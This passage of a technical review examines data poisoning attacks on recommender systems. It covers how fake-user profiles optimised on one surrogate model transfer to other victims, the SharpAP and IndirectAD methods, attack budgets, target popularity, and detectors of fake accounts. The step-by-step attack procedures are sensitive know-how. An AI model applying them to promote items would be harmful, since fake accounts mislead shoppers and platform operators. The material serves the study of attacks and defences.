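The victim may be a very different kind of model from the attacker's surrogate. To test whether fake profiles still work in that case, researchers add the profiles to the training data of several other models and retrain each one from scratch. The target item usually gains some exposure on all of them, but the size of the gain varies widely and is sometimes larger on another model than on the surrogate.

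### Why a profile made for one model can work on another

Many recommenders learn their user and item vectors from the same clicks and recommend items close to the user, though they measure closeness differently. Tang and colleagues suggest that fake users therefore pull the target towards the real users in whatever space the victim learns. One of their victims, collaborative metric learning (CML), ranks items by distance from the user instead of by inner product. In the one-factor model, a fake user who clicks T and A moves T from 0 to 0.081, while the real users stay at 1. The inner product with a real user rises from 0 to 0.081 and the distance falls from 1 to 0.919, so both kinds of model score T higher.

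This can only be part of the explanation, because some victim models have no vectors. An item-based neighbourhood method compares columns of clicks. Suppose all three real users have clicked A, nobody has clicked T, and one fake user clicks both. One of the four users who clicked A or T has now clicked both, so the overlap between the columns rises from 0 to 0.25. The method can then start recommending T to people who clicked A. As in matrix factorisation, the filler ties the target to something real users already like.

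Attacks can also transfer from neighbourhood methods to neural models. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019), fake profiles optimised against a neighbourhood method also promoted target items on NCF and on BPR, a form of matrix factorisation trained only to score clicked items above unclicked ones. With 0.5% fake users on MovieLens, the attack improved the hit ratio 4.7-fold after transfer, compared with 15-fold on the model it was made for. The paper attributes this transfer to the similar correlations that most collaborative-filtering models learn from users' histories.

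### Six victims on Gowalla

Tang and colleagues ran the first broad test of an accurately optimised attack. They used check-ins by about 13,100 users at 14,000 places on the service Gowalla. They optimised 131 fake users (1% of the real number) against a WRMF surrogate, computing the gradient from the last 10% of its training steps. The attack promoted five popular places together, and a user counted as a hit if any of them appeared in their top 50 recommendations.

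| Victim | HR@50 before | HR@50 after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same as surrogate) | 0.1014 | 0.1405 | 39% |
| Item autoencoder | 0.1043 | 0.1268 | 22% |
| NCF | 0.1177 | 0.1254 | 7% |
| Mult-VAE | 0.0957 | 0.1682 | 76% |
| CML | 0.1159 | 0.1595 | 38% |
| ItemCF (item-based neighbours) | 0.1498 | 0.2554 | 70% |

The attacker designed the profiles for WRMF, but the gains on Mult-VAE and ItemCF were almost twice as large. The gain on CML was about the same as on WRMF, which fits the idea that the pull works under either model's measure of closeness. The attack reached only about 100 more people on NCF, compared with almost 1,400 on ItemCF.

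NCF's apparent robustness depends on which items the attacker promotes. When the targets were five less popular places, from the 75th to the 95th percentile of clicks, NCF's hit ratio doubled from 0.0287 to 0.0577, while WRMF's rose by 71%. Because the ranking of models by robustness changes with the targets, one set of targets is a poor basis for it. Accuracy doesn't explain the differences in robustness, since five of the six models recommended real items about equally well and only ItemCF was clearly worse.

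Transfer also depended on the surrogate. A WRMF surrogate trained by alternating regressions, with only the direct part of the gradient, transferred much worse in most cases. With the item autoencoder as surrogate, unrolling 10% of the training steps mostly gave no better transfer than using the direct part alone. The direct-only version did especially well on Mult-VAE. Tang and colleagues think this may be because both models are autoencoders.

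### Changing only the number of layers

Huang and colleagues also reported that their attack transfers, but their test was much narrower, since the surrogate and the victim were both NeuMF and differed only in the number of layers. With 5% fake users on MovieLens 100K, HR@10 for random targets was 0.0150, almost the same as the 0.0151 they got when the attacker knew the exact structure. For unpopular targets, HR@10 was 0.0141, compared with 0.0206 when the attacker knew the structure.

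This result is useful for assessing an attacker who knows that the site runs NeuMF and has to guess the size of the network, but it is not evidence that the same fake profiles would promote items on a graph model or an autoencoder.

### Leg-UP across six star-rating models

Most transfer tests use clicks, but Lin and colleagues tested Leg-UP on victims that predict star ratings. They optimised 50 fake users against a WRMF surrogate and retrained six victims. The table gives the target's HR@10 after the attack.

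| Victim | MovieLens 100K | FilmTrust | Automotive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 0.8575 | 0.9588 | 0.8776 |
| NMF | 0.2461 | 0.3443 | 0.1642 |
| User autoencoder | 0.6450 | 0.9997 | 0.6369 |
| Item autoencoder | 0.0145 | 0.7180 | 0.9955 |
| NeuMF | 0.1833 | 0.4546 | 0.3333 |
| Slope One | 0.5835 | 0.4061 | 0.1133 |

A model's family does not predict these results well. SVD and NMF are both matrix factorisation models, like the surrogate, but the attack put the target on three to five times as many lists with SVD as with NMF. One likely reason is that this kind of SVD also learns a general rating level for each item, so 50 new five-star ratings raise the target for every user. The item autoencoder was the hardest model to attack on MovieLens 100K and the easiest on Automotive, so the data can matter as much as the model.

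Slope One uses no vectors and predicts a rating by taking the user's ratings of other items and adding the average gap between those items and the new one. If fake users give a filler three stars and the target five, the gap is two, and a user who gave the filler four stars is predicted to give the target six. The attack can succeed on a rating predictor without moving the target in any shared vector space. This makes transfer look easier here than it would be with click data, where a fake user can't rate the target above the fillers.

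Lin and colleagues also compared two surrogates for Leg-UP, the item autoencoder and the factorisation model SVD++, on Amazon data for tools and for groceries. SVD++ gave the stronger attack on all six victim models in both datasets, even when the victim was the item autoencoder. For that victim on the tools data, the hit ratio was 0.9348 with SVD++ and 0.7083 with the matching surrogate, so an attacker who copied the victim's model type would have done worse.

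They conclude that changing the surrogate usually makes little difference. This is true of most of the pairs, but on the tools data, changing the surrogate raised the user autoencoder's hit ratio from 0.0041, at which the attack looks useless, to 1.0000, at which it reaches every user.

### Transfer with a handful of accounts

*IndirectAD*, the attack that promotes a target item through one that is easier to promote, used between 1 and 15 fake users. The attacker trained a WRMF surrogate on half of the users, and the victim models trained on the complete data, so the test changes both the data and the model. The table gives HR@20 as a percentage of the attacker's target users, with fake users equal to 0.1% of the real users in the attacker's half.

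| Victim | Amazon Books: before | After | Amazon Arts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0 | 1.14% | 0.011% | 0.734% |
| Item autoencoder | 0 | 0.76% | 0.014% | 0.111% |
| Mult-VAE | 0 | 0.76% | 0.052% | 0.780% |

The paper describes this as transfer without significant loss of effectiveness. That is fair for Mult-VAE, but on the Arts data the attack's gain against the item autoencoder was less than a seventh of its gain against WRMF. All the percentages for Books are multiples of 1/1,050, so the attack probably reached 12 of 1,050 people on WRMF and 8 on each of the other two models, a difference too small to support much of a comparison.

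In the same paper, an attack with four fake users on the Arts data multiplied the hit ratio by about 2.2 on both WRMF, the original model, and Mult-VAE, the model it was transferred to. The hit ratio rose from 0.0127% to 0.0285% on WRMF and from 0.0761% to 0.1680% on Mult-VAE. Mult-VAE started much higher, so its higher final figure doesn't show that the attack worked better after transfer.

On MovieLens 1M, the smallest attack used one fake user and raised the hit ratio on Mult-VAE from 7.04% to 7.25%. The unattacked Mult-VAE scored 6.41% in the comparison with three fake users, so the two unattacked scores differed by 0.63 percentage points, three times the attack's gain of 0.21 points.

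### SharpAP: allowing for a different victim

In all these attacks, the attacker optimises against one surrogate and checks afterwards whether the profiles transfer. Xie and colleagues tried to make transfer part of the objective. Their method, SharpAP, is an addition to existing gradient-based attacks. It assumes that the victim will resemble the surrogate but differ from it in the way that is worst for the attacker:

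$$\min_{\hat X}\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta;X,\hat X)$$

The inner training problem and the outer choice of fake profiles $\hat X$ are unchanged. The new part is the maximum over $\Delta$, a shift of the trained parameters with total length at most $\varepsilon$.

Finding the worst shift exactly would be hard, so SharpAP treats the attacker's loss as a straight slope near $\theta^*$ and takes a single step uphill:

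$$\Delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\|}$$

One round of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the real and fake users.
2. Compute how the attacker's loss responds to the surrogate's parameters, and shift them by $\Delta$.
3. Compute the gradient for the fake profiles at the shifted parameters.
4. Update the profiles, let each fake user keep only its highest-scoring items up to the limit, and return to step 1.

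The shift needs one more backward pass per round. On MovieLens 1M, adding the shift to the attack of Tang and colleagues increased the running time from 465 to 483 seconds.

The shift can change which profiles an attack selects. Suppose one set of profiles gives an attack loss of 1.0, but the loss rises steeply nearby, with a gradient of length 10. Another set gives a loss of 1.2 with a gradient of length 2. An ordinary attack selects the first set because its loss is lower. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the worst nearby losses are about 1.5 and 1.3, so SharpAP selects the second.

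### What SharpAP gained

Xie and colleagues used WRMF as the surrogate, with 60 fake users on MovieLens 1M and five random target films. They averaged results over ten runs with different targets and starting values. The victims were WRMF, BPR, LightGCN and two extensions of LightGCN, SGL and SimGCL. SGL and SimGCL add a second training goal of giving a user or item similar vectors when the graph is slightly altered or noise is added. The older attack is from Tang and colleagues, and the percentages are gains over no attack.

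| Victim | HR@20: no attack | Older attack | With SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0.0614 | 0.0743 (+21%) | 0.0783 (+28%) |
| BPR | 0.0294 | 0.0333 (+13%) | 0.0434 (+48%) |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0491 (+18%) | 0.0642 (+54%) |
| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0196 (+15%) | 0.0229 (+34%) |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 | 0.0203 (+34%) | 0.0234 (+54%) |

On LightGCN, the older attack put a target on the lists of about 45 more people out of 6,014, and SharpAP's extra step tripled that gain to about 135. On WRMF itself, the extra step added only about 24 people.

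The argument for SharpAP starts from the claim that transfer "inevitably suffers" when the victim's structure differs from the surrogate's. The results don't quite agree. In relative terms the older attack did better on SimGCL than on its own surrogate, and the difference between 21% on WRMF and 18% on LightGCN is well within the variation between runs. The opening illustration of the problem, which uses HR@10, shows the older attack gaining 32% on WRMF and 16% to 22% on three other models. SimGCL isn't among them. (Counted in people, WRMF does come first in the table, with about 78 more users reached, compared with 31 on SimGCL.)

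The claim is harder to defend given the results on the other two datasets, Gowalla and Amazon books. The next table gives the relative gains in HR@20 on both.

| Victim | Gowalla: older attack | With SharpAP | Amazon: older attack | With SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 13% | 19% | 13% | 20% |
| BPR | 10% | 30% | 8% | 20% |
| LightGCN | 67% | 115% | 8% | 19% |
| SGL | 66% | 99% | 5% | 15% |
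| SimGCL | 31% | 47% | 32% | 45% |

On Gowalla, the older attack was far more effective on all three graph models than on its own surrogate, this time in the number of people shown the target as well as in relative gain. On the Amazon data, the hit ratios are tiny, even though the relative gains are reasonably large. On WRMF, about 526 fake users put a target on the lists of 11 more people with the older attack and 17 more with SharpAP.

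These figures also conflict with *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, which describes LightGCN as more robust than WRMF and NCF, possibly because of its graph convolutions. The paper also reports that the 2016 attack on matrix factorisation fails to transfer to NCF and LightGCN, which it attributes to the attack being tailored to matrix factorisation. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, that attack was weak even without transfer, gaining only 9% on WRMF. It gained 4% on LightGCN but 18% on SimGCL.

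### Does the proof explain the gains?

Xie and colleagues support SharpAP with a proof. Write $\theta^v$ for the victim's parameters and suppose that they lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the surrogate's. If the gradient of the attacker's loss can't change faster than some constant $M$ allows, then

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^v)\;\le\;L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\|+\tfrac12M\varepsilon^2$$

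SharpAP approximately minimises the first two terms on the right. The mathematics is standard and correct if the victim lies nearby, but that assumption is the weak point. The paper defends it on the grounds that recommenders trained on the same data place users and items in a common space, so their solutions should end up in the same region.

But the coordinates of that space are arbitrary. In the one-factor model, flipping the sign of every factor changes the real users and A to −1 and B to 1. The scores stay the same because the two minus signs in each product cancel, but five numbers have each moved by 2. That is a Euclidean distance of about 4.5, or 90 times the $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 in the experiments. With more factors, any rotation of all the vectors together leaves the scores unchanged, and the random starting values help determine which rotation training produces. Two runs of the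 same WRMF model therefore needn't be near each other in the sense used in the proof.

Models also differ in size. In Tang and colleagues' Gowalla tests, WRMF had 128 numbers per user and CML had 256, so one model's parameters can't be subtracted from the other's.

This problem can be partly fixed if the attacker's loss depends only on inner products. Before measuring the distance between the models, one can pad the shorter vectors with zeros and rotate the victim's vectors to match the surrogate's as closely as possible. The proof then covers any victim within 0.05 of the surrogate after this alignment. However, 0.05 is a very short distance for a whole model. MovieLens 1M has 9,246 users and items in these experiments, so if every vector has a length of 1 and is off by just 1%, the total distance is about 0.96, nearly 20 times the limit. Xie and colleagues don't report how far apart their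 trained models were, with or without alignment. The fix also doesn't help with a victim such as NCF, which replaces the inner product with a network.

They also plot the attacker's loss around the trained surrogate and find a smoother surface with SharpAP, but the plot covers a far larger region than the proof. They move the parameters along two random directions, adding up to ten times a standard normal draw to each parameter. If WRMF has 64 factors, neighbouring points on the plot are about 800 apart, while the proof covers a radius of 0.05. Unless the directions were scaled down first, which the description doesn't mention, most of the plot shows models that no longer recommend anything sensible.

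So the proof doesn't explain the transfer, but the experiments still support the method as a practical improvement. Xie and colleagues added the extra step to five attacks and tested each on five victims and three datasets. The step raised the average HR@20 in all 75 comparisons, even when the victim was WRMF, where there was no structural difference to overcome. Perhaps it makes the profiles less dependent on the details of one training run, which would help on any victim. The experiments don't include a comparison with a random shift of the same length, which would show whether the uphill direction matters.

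A moderate radius $\varepsilon$ worked best of the five values tested with LightGCN as the victim. An attacker who can't see the victim model would have to guess the best value.

### A graph model as the surrogate

Xie and colleagues repeated the MovieLens 1M test using the newer LightGCN instead of WRMF as the surrogate. The older attack then did better on LightGCN, where HR@20 rose from 0.0491 to 0.0532, but worse on WRMF, BPR and SGL. The drop on SGL is surprising because SGL is LightGCN with an added training goal. Xie and colleagues suggest that the fake profiles overfit to patterns in the graph that only LightGCN picks up.

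With SharpAP, the simpler surrogate produced the stronger attack even when LightGCN was the victim, scoring 0.0642 against 0.0608. It also did better with each of the other four attacks tested. Together with the SVD++ results of Lin and colleagues, this suggests that a surrogate doesn't have to resemble the victim, and it may matter more that its gradients are easy to follow.

Some of these numbers may be unreliable. With SharpAP added to the older attack, the two surrogates give the same average results on WRMF and BPR to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two separately optimised sets of profiles. The unattacked SimGCL also has a hit ratio of 0.0242 in this test and 0.0152 in the main one, although the attacker's choice of surrogate can't affect an unattacked model. Neither problem affects the comparison on LightGCN.

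### Several surrogates, and other kinds of recommender

An attacker who doesn't know the victim could optimise against several models at once, by minimising a weighted sum of the attack losses on all of them:

$$\min_{\hat X}\;\sum_m w_m\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_m^*)$$

Here $\theta_m^*$ are the parameters of surrogate $m$ after training on the real and fake users. Tang and colleagues proposed such an ensemble in 2020 and noted that it had worked in other fields but had been little explored for recommenders. Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues tried different surrogates, but one at a time. The ensemble would replace SharpAP's imaginary neighbours with real models of different types. Its main drawback is that each update requires training every surrogate. The weights would also have to be chosen carefully, since WRMF's scores mostly lie between 0 and 1 while BPR's can take any size, so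 one model's loss could easily dominate the sum.

Attackers can also make the surrogate more like the victim through model extraction, which Wang and colleagues' survey describes as a form of distillation. But the surrogates that imitated the victim most closely in Yue and colleagues' work didn't produce the strongest attacks, so closer agreement with the victim doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

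Sequential recommenders learn from the order of clicks, but a profile optimised on WRMF is an unordered set. To transfer the profile to a sequential recommender, the attacker has to choose an order, and the surrogate doesn't help determine it. The tests above don't have this problem. Xie and colleagues tested DDSP, an attack that other researchers had designed for sequential recommenders, and it worked about as well as the other attacks on their five victim models. But they optimised its profiles afresh on WRMF, so they reused the attack's objective but not its original profiles.

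As noted earlier, Leg-UP's fake users barely changed the target's exposure in RecFormer, a language-model recommender. This would be expected if the attack relies on clicks that tie the target to other items and RecFormer relies mostly on words, but the result covers only one model and one dataset. Researchers are also designing poisoning attacks, such as *AlignPoison* (2026), specifically for generative recommenders, which produce the next item as a sequence of tokens.

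### Separating loss, architecture and data

When a victim differs from the surrogate in several ways at once, a weak result doesn't show which difference was responsible. Xie and colleagues' results can roughly isolate the effect of the training loss, because two of their victims, WRMF and BPR, differ mainly in that loss and both score an item by an inner product of two vectors. With the older attack, the relative gain was lower on BPR than on WRMF on all three datasets (13% vs. 21%, 10% vs. 13%, and 8% vs. 13%), so a different loss seems to weaken the attack somewhat. With SharpAP, the gain on BPR was at least as large as on WRMF on each dataset.

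LightGCN normally uses the same loss as BPR, so switching from BPR to LightGCN mostly changes the architecture. With that switch, the older attack's gain rose from 13% to 18% on MovieLens 1M and from 10% to 67% on Gowalla, and stayed at 8% on the Amazon data. Adding a graph didn't protect the recommender on any of the three datasets. The effect of architecture is harder to isolate with CML, which changes both the loss and the measure of closeness.

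Huang and colleagues tested the effect of limited data alone by using NeuMF as both surrogate and victim and hiding part of MovieLens 1M from the attacker. With 5% fake users and the complete data, HR@10 was 0.0099. It fell only to 0.0092 when the attacker saw 30% of the ratings, and to 0.0091 when the attacker saw all the ratings of 30% of the users. Random fillers gave 0.0069. But the attacker still saw a sample of the victim's own training data. Data from last year or from a similar site would differ more from what the victim trained on. The test in *IndirectAD* doesn't show how much that difference matters, because it has no run in which the attacker has the complete data.

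An outsider can't know how many factors the victim model uses or how strongly it is regularised, but these experiments didn't test the effect of changing either setting alone. Lin and colleagues point out that real recommenders usually combine several models and that operators update them often. The transfer tests all used single victim models trained on a fixed dataset.

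## What limits the attacks: budget, item popularity, detection and robust training

Most of the attacks so far used 1% to 5% as many fake users as real ones. On a site with ten million customers, 1% means 100,000 accounts, each with a history that someone has to create. It therefore matters how much of the effect remains with fewer accounts.

### What each fake account achieves

Huang and colleagues ran their poison-model attack on NeuMF at four attack sizes. The table converts their average hit ratios on MovieLens 100K, which has 943 real users, into numbers of users.

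| Fake users | HR@10, random target | Extra people reached | HR@10, unpopular target | Extra people reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | | 0 | |
| 5 (0.5%) | 0.0034 | 0.8 | 0.0007 | 0.7 |
| 9 (1%) | 0.0046 | 2.0 | 0.0019 | 1.8 |
| 28 (3%) | 0.0100 | 7.1 | 0.0111 | 10.5 |
| 47 (5%) | 0.0151 | 11.9 | 0.0206 | 19.4 |

Like the 5% attack, the smaller attacks all used more accounts than the number of people they reached. For unpopular targets, small attacks also reached the fewest people per account, at 0.13 with five accounts compared with 0.41 with 47. This is probably because the first few accounts lift the target through ranks that nobody looks at. The pattern doesn't always hold, since attacks on random targets on Last.fm reached about 0.4 people per account at all four sizes.

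An attacker can't reliably make up for having few accounts by giving each one a longer profile. Huang and colleagues varied the number of filler items in each profile from 10 to 50. On MovieLens 100K the attack worked best with 20, while on Last.fm its effect fell and then rose as fillers were added. They suggest that a long profile includes fillers that don't help the target item or that compete with it for places on the recommendation list.

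Limited data seems to hurt the attacker less than a limited number of accounts. The poison-model attack lost little when the attacker had only 30% of the ratings in MovieLens 1M. In the same test, the bandwagon attack's hit ratio fell from 0.0080 to 0.0060, and the matrix-factorisation attack's from 0.0060 to 0.0040. Random fillers, which need no data, then did better than both, at 0.0069. The bandwagon attack's drop may be mostly chance, since the test averaged over just five target films. The attack needs only a list of popular films, and 300,000 ratings should be plenty to identify them. If the drop is chance, the small loss for the poison model is uncertain too.

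### Popular and obscure targets

Huang and colleagues found that unpopular items gain the most from an attack. On Last.fm, 5% fake users multiplied the hit ratio of unpopular artists by more than 50 and that of randomly chosen artists by 10. Tang and colleagues concluded instead that obscure items are the hardest to promote. The next table shows their Gowalla results for two victim models and four groups of places, from the most visited 5% (head) to the least visited half (tail). Each attack promoted five places at once.

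| Targets | WRMF: HR@50 before | After | Extra people | NCF: HR@50 before | After | Extra people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.1014 | 0.1405 | 510 | 0.1177 | 0.1254 | 100 |
| Upper torso | 0.0345 | 0.0590 | 320 | 0.0287 | 0.0577 | 380 |
| Lower torso | 0.0070 | 0.0287 | 280 | 0.0106 | 0.0264 | 210 |
| Tail | 0.0005 | 0.0183 | 230 | 0.0018 | 0.0175 | 210 |

On WRMF, the attack multiplied the hit ratio of unpopular (tail) places by 37 and that of popular (head) places by only 1.4, but it reached more than twice as many new people with the popular places. Huang and colleagues focused mainly on the relative increase, and Tang and colleagues on the number of people reached.

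The two papers also agree about NeuMF, the one model they share. Huang and colleagues attacked it, and Tang and colleagues used it as their implementation of NCF. It is the only one of the six victim models on Gowalla for which tail places gained more people than head places did. But unpopular targets don't always do better on NeuMF. They gained more people than random targets did on MovieLens 100K, but fewer on Last.fm and MovieLens 1M.

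A hit ratio of 0.0183 is close to average exposure. If all 14,000 places on Gowalla were recommended equally often, any five of them together would reach about 1.8% of users. The attack therefore took five places that were almost never recommended and made them about as visible as typical ones. The owner of an obscure shop may find that worth paying for, but the five places together still reach less than 2% of users.

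Tang and colleagues suggest that obscure items start further from real users in the space the model learns. Huang and colleagues point to competition, since promoting an item also promotes items related to it, and an item with few ratings has few related items. Both effects could occur.

### A bridge to the target

*IndirectAD*, which promotes the target through a trigger item, is aimed at both problems, small budgets and unappealing targets. The method has four steps:

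1. Train a WRMF surrogate on whatever part of the data is available.
2. For each candidate trigger, run one round of optimisation to promote it and record how far the attack loss falls. Choose the item with the largest fall.
3. Create fake users who click random items, and add the trigger and the target to every profile.
4. Retrain the surrogate, adjust the profiles to lower a weighted sum of two promotion losses, put the pair back into the profiles, and repeat.

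The weighted sum is

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{trigger}}$$

with $\alpha=0.5$ in the main experiments. Trying all 20,679 books in the Amazon data as triggers took about 3.4 hours. Trying only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the hit ratio.

With ten fake users (0.1%), the attack put a book in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of a group of similar readers, while Tang and colleagues' attack put it in nobody's. Among a random third of all readers, whose tastes differ more, the share fell to 0.40%.

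The baseline's zero was not repeated in a later test in the same paper, which again used Amazon books, WRMF, 0.1% fake users (ten accounts) and random readers. The baseline reached 0.31% and *IndirectAD* 0.74%, so the trigger roughly doubled the attack's effect. With 0.05% fake users (five accounts), the figures were 0.15% and 0.19%, with overlapping margins of error, so the trigger may have added nothing.

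It's also unclear whether the benefit comes from promoting the trigger. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the weight on the trigger's promotion from 90% to 10%, but the hit ratio stayed between 0.95% and 1.04%. Perhaps the benefit comes mostly from making every fake user click one well-chosen filler, which was enough in the one-factor model. A run with $\alpha=1$ and the pair still in every profile would settle the question, but the paper doesn't include one.

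The paper's premise, that earlier attacks needed at least 1% fake users, is too strong. Fang and colleagues had already reported large relative gains on Yelp with 0.5% fake users. Wang and colleagues' survey of poisoning attacks describes one by Chengzhi Huang and Hui Li (2023) that injects a single fake user, although one user is not such a small fraction of a dataset of a few thousand people.

### Eight attacks under one protocol

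Papers differ in their datasets, budgets and baselines, so their hit ratios can rarely be compared directly. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) built *RecAD*, a software library for running attacks and defences under common settings. They gave three learned attacks 20% of the data and the hand-designed attacks all of it. In the table, WGAN is a plain Wasserstein GAN, and the hand-designed row shows the best result in each column from the random, average, segmented and bandwagon attacks.

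| Attack | MovieLens 1M: HR@10 | HR@50 | Yelp: HR@10 | HR@50 | Amazon games: HR@10 | HR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0050 | 0.0297 | 0.0114 | 0.0375 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Best hand-designed | 0.0069 | 0.0288 | 0.0078 | 0.0257 | 0.0397 | 0.0675 |
| WGAN | 0.0023 | 0.0149 | 0.0143 | 0.0254 | 0.1646 | 0.2043 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.0078 | 0.0459 | 0.0187 | 0.0465 | 0.0441 | 0.4278 |
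| AUSH | 0.0071 | 0.0434 | 0.0135 | 0.0393 | 0.0583 | 0.4392 |
| Leg-UP | 0.0094 | 0.0283 | 0.0068 | 0.0162 | 0.1847 | 0.2286 |

The attack of Tang and colleagues and AUSH were the only two that raised the target's hit ratio in all six columns. On Yelp, the other six attacks all lowered HR@50, so a seller who used them would have made the target item less visible. Leg-UP has the highest HR@10 on MovieLens and Amazon, so Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they call Tang's attack and AUSH the best on every measure and dataset. Leg-UP's results are erratic, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its training three models at once.

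The results depend more on the dataset than on the attack. On MovieLens 1M, the best HR@10 means that the target item enters the top ten for 26 extra users out of 5,950. On the much smaller Amazon dataset, it does so for almost 590 out of 3,179. The comparison gives no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

In a separate test, Leg-UP and the attack by Tang and colleagues tended to improve as the attacker saw more of the data, though Tang and colleagues' attack became slightly less effective at 50%. The main comparison shows that 20% can still be enough for an effective attack.

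A second library, *ARLib* by Ma, Wang and Li, implements 14 attacks and ten recommenders, most of them graph models. It leaves out Tang and colleagues' attack, which was the most consistent in the *RecAD* tests. Only four of the eight attacks above (random, bandwagon, AUSH and Leg-UP) appear in both libraries, so running one library can't confirm much of the other's ranking of attacks.

### Evidence from live sites

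Researchers have manipulated recommendations on real websites, but not with the neural attacks in this literature. Huang and colleagues describe work by Xingyu Xing and colleagues (2013), who showed that YouTube, Amazon and Google were vulnerable to malicious web pages that make a visitor's browser send requests to these sites. The requests add items to the visitor's history, which changes their recommendations. This attack uses no fake accounts and is hard to do on a large scale.

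Guolei Yang, Neil Gong and Ying Cai (2017) attacked "people also viewed" lists, which some sites compute from how often visitors view two items together. They treated the choice of fake visits as an optimisation problem and attacked sites including YouTube, eBay, Amazon and Yelp. Because such lists depend on simple counts of pairs, these results are little evidence of whether similar attacks would work on a factorisation or graph model trained on full histories.

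Sellers have a financial motive to attack recommender systems. Tang and colleagues cite a report that one extra star in a product's rating raises the seller's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. But that figure concerns the rating shoppers see, and the value of a place on a recommendation list could be quite different. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that nobody has worked out how an attack's cost relates to its economic return.

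They also point out that experiments measure the effect immediately after the attack, while a working site keeps collecting genuine data, which could weaken the attack. In the one-factor model, one fake user gave the target a factor of 0.081 when there were three real users. With six real users of the same kind, none of whom clicks the target, the factor falls to (1/3)/(6 + 1/9 + 1), or 0.047. An attacker on a growing site would have to keep adding accounts to maintain the same effect. But if the recommendations win the target some genuine clicks, those clicks could keep it visible after the influence of the fake ones has weakened. None of the benchmark experiments runs long enough to test this.

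*IndirectAD* says that its results are not evidence about commercial platforms, where an attacker would also face the cost of accounts, checks on the timing of activity, and systems for detecting bots and fraud.

### Detecting fake users by their ratings

An operator can try to remove fake users before training. The usual approach is to describe each user by a few statistics and train a classifier on examples of real and fake users. One common statistic is the rating deviation from mean agreement:

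$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|y_{ui}-\bar y_i|}{c_i}$$

Here $I_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ rated, $y_{ui}$ is the user's rating of item $i$, $\bar y_i$ is the item's average rating and $c_i$ is its number of ratings. The measure is high for users whose ratings are far from the average on items that few people have rated.

If a film has four genuine ratings that average three stars, one fake five-star rating raises the average to 3.4, and the film adds (5 − 3.4)/5, or 0.32, to the sum for that fake user. A filler film with 200 ratings adds only 0.005 if the user's rating is one star off the average, so the target film makes the fake user stand out. But if 47 fake users all give the target five stars, they raise its average to 4.84 and it adds just 0.003 for each of them, so it no longer makes them stand out.

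Huang and colleagues therefore used a two-stage detector. First, a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses five statistics of this kind to pick out suspicious users. The detector then counts how many of these users gave each item the top rating. If more than four did, it treats the item as a suspected target, and it labels as fake only users who gave a suspected target the top rating.

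This worked very well against simple attacks. With 47 fake users on MovieLens 100K, it missed 0.2% of those with random fillers and wrongly flagged almost no real users. Against the poison-model attack, it missed between 23% and 38% of the fake users, depending on the attack's size, and wrongly flagged about 13% of the real ones. The second stage hardly reduced these false alarms because the suspicious group already contained around 130 real people, enough to give any popular film more than four top ratings.

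Even this imperfect filter removed most of the attack's effect. With 47 fake users, it lowered the target's HR@10 from 0.0151 to 0.0067, compared with 0.0025 without an attack. With nine or fewer fake users, the poison model did no better than random fillers. But the filter also discards the histories of one customer in eight.

The test also favored the detector, because Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attack, on 300 fake users made by that same attack. As Cheng and colleagues note, real sites rarely have data in which the fake users are known, and an operator facing a new attack would have no examples of it. If the site records only clicks, the rating statistics are useless, because every click has the same value.

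### Detectors that have not seen the attack

The *RecAD* comparison includes detectors that learn from labelled fake users and others that don't. The table combines some of its results with those of Huang and colleagues for 47 fake users. In the table, PCA is a detector based on principal component analysis. FAP (fraudulent action propagation) starts from suspicious actions and spreads suspicion along the links between users and items.

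| Detector | Learns from labelled fakes | Attack | Fake users caught | Real users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage classifier | Yes | Poison model | 77% | 13% |
| BayesDetector | Yes | Tang and colleagues | 91% | 5% |
| BayesDetector | Yes | Leg-UP | 91% | 6% |
| FAP | No | Tang and colleagues | 18% | 1% |
| FAP | No | Leg-UP | 33% | 0% |
| PCA | No | Tang and colleagues | 3% | 2% |
| PCA | No | Leg-UP | 6% | 1% |

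Labels make an enormous difference. Without them, both detectors missed at least two-thirds of the fake users from these attacks. (FAP appears to do much better against hand-designed profiles, but some of those figures can't be right. For the random attack, the paper gives a recall of 0.647 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.967. With that recall, F1 can't exceed 0.79.)

BayesDetector's good results should be discounted heavily. Wang and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) and the share of fakes caught. These figures imply that about 39% of the accounts in the test were fake. On a site where fake users number 1% of real ones, the same detector would flag roughly six real people for every fake account. Its results, and those of two other supervised detectors, also barely change from one attack to another, which is odd because the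 attacks build profiles so differently. Perhaps most of the labelled fakes came from one fixed set rather than from the attack under test.

Catching fake users is also different from protecting the recommendations. After filtering MovieLens 1M with the PCA detector, Wang and colleagues found that Leg-UP dropped from the best attack on HR@10 to the worst, while the targets of two other attacks rose. If the detector caught only 6% of Leg-UP's profiles there too, their removal can hardly explain the drop. Leg-UP's instability between training runs is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should report both how well a detector catches fake users and how well it protects the recommendations.

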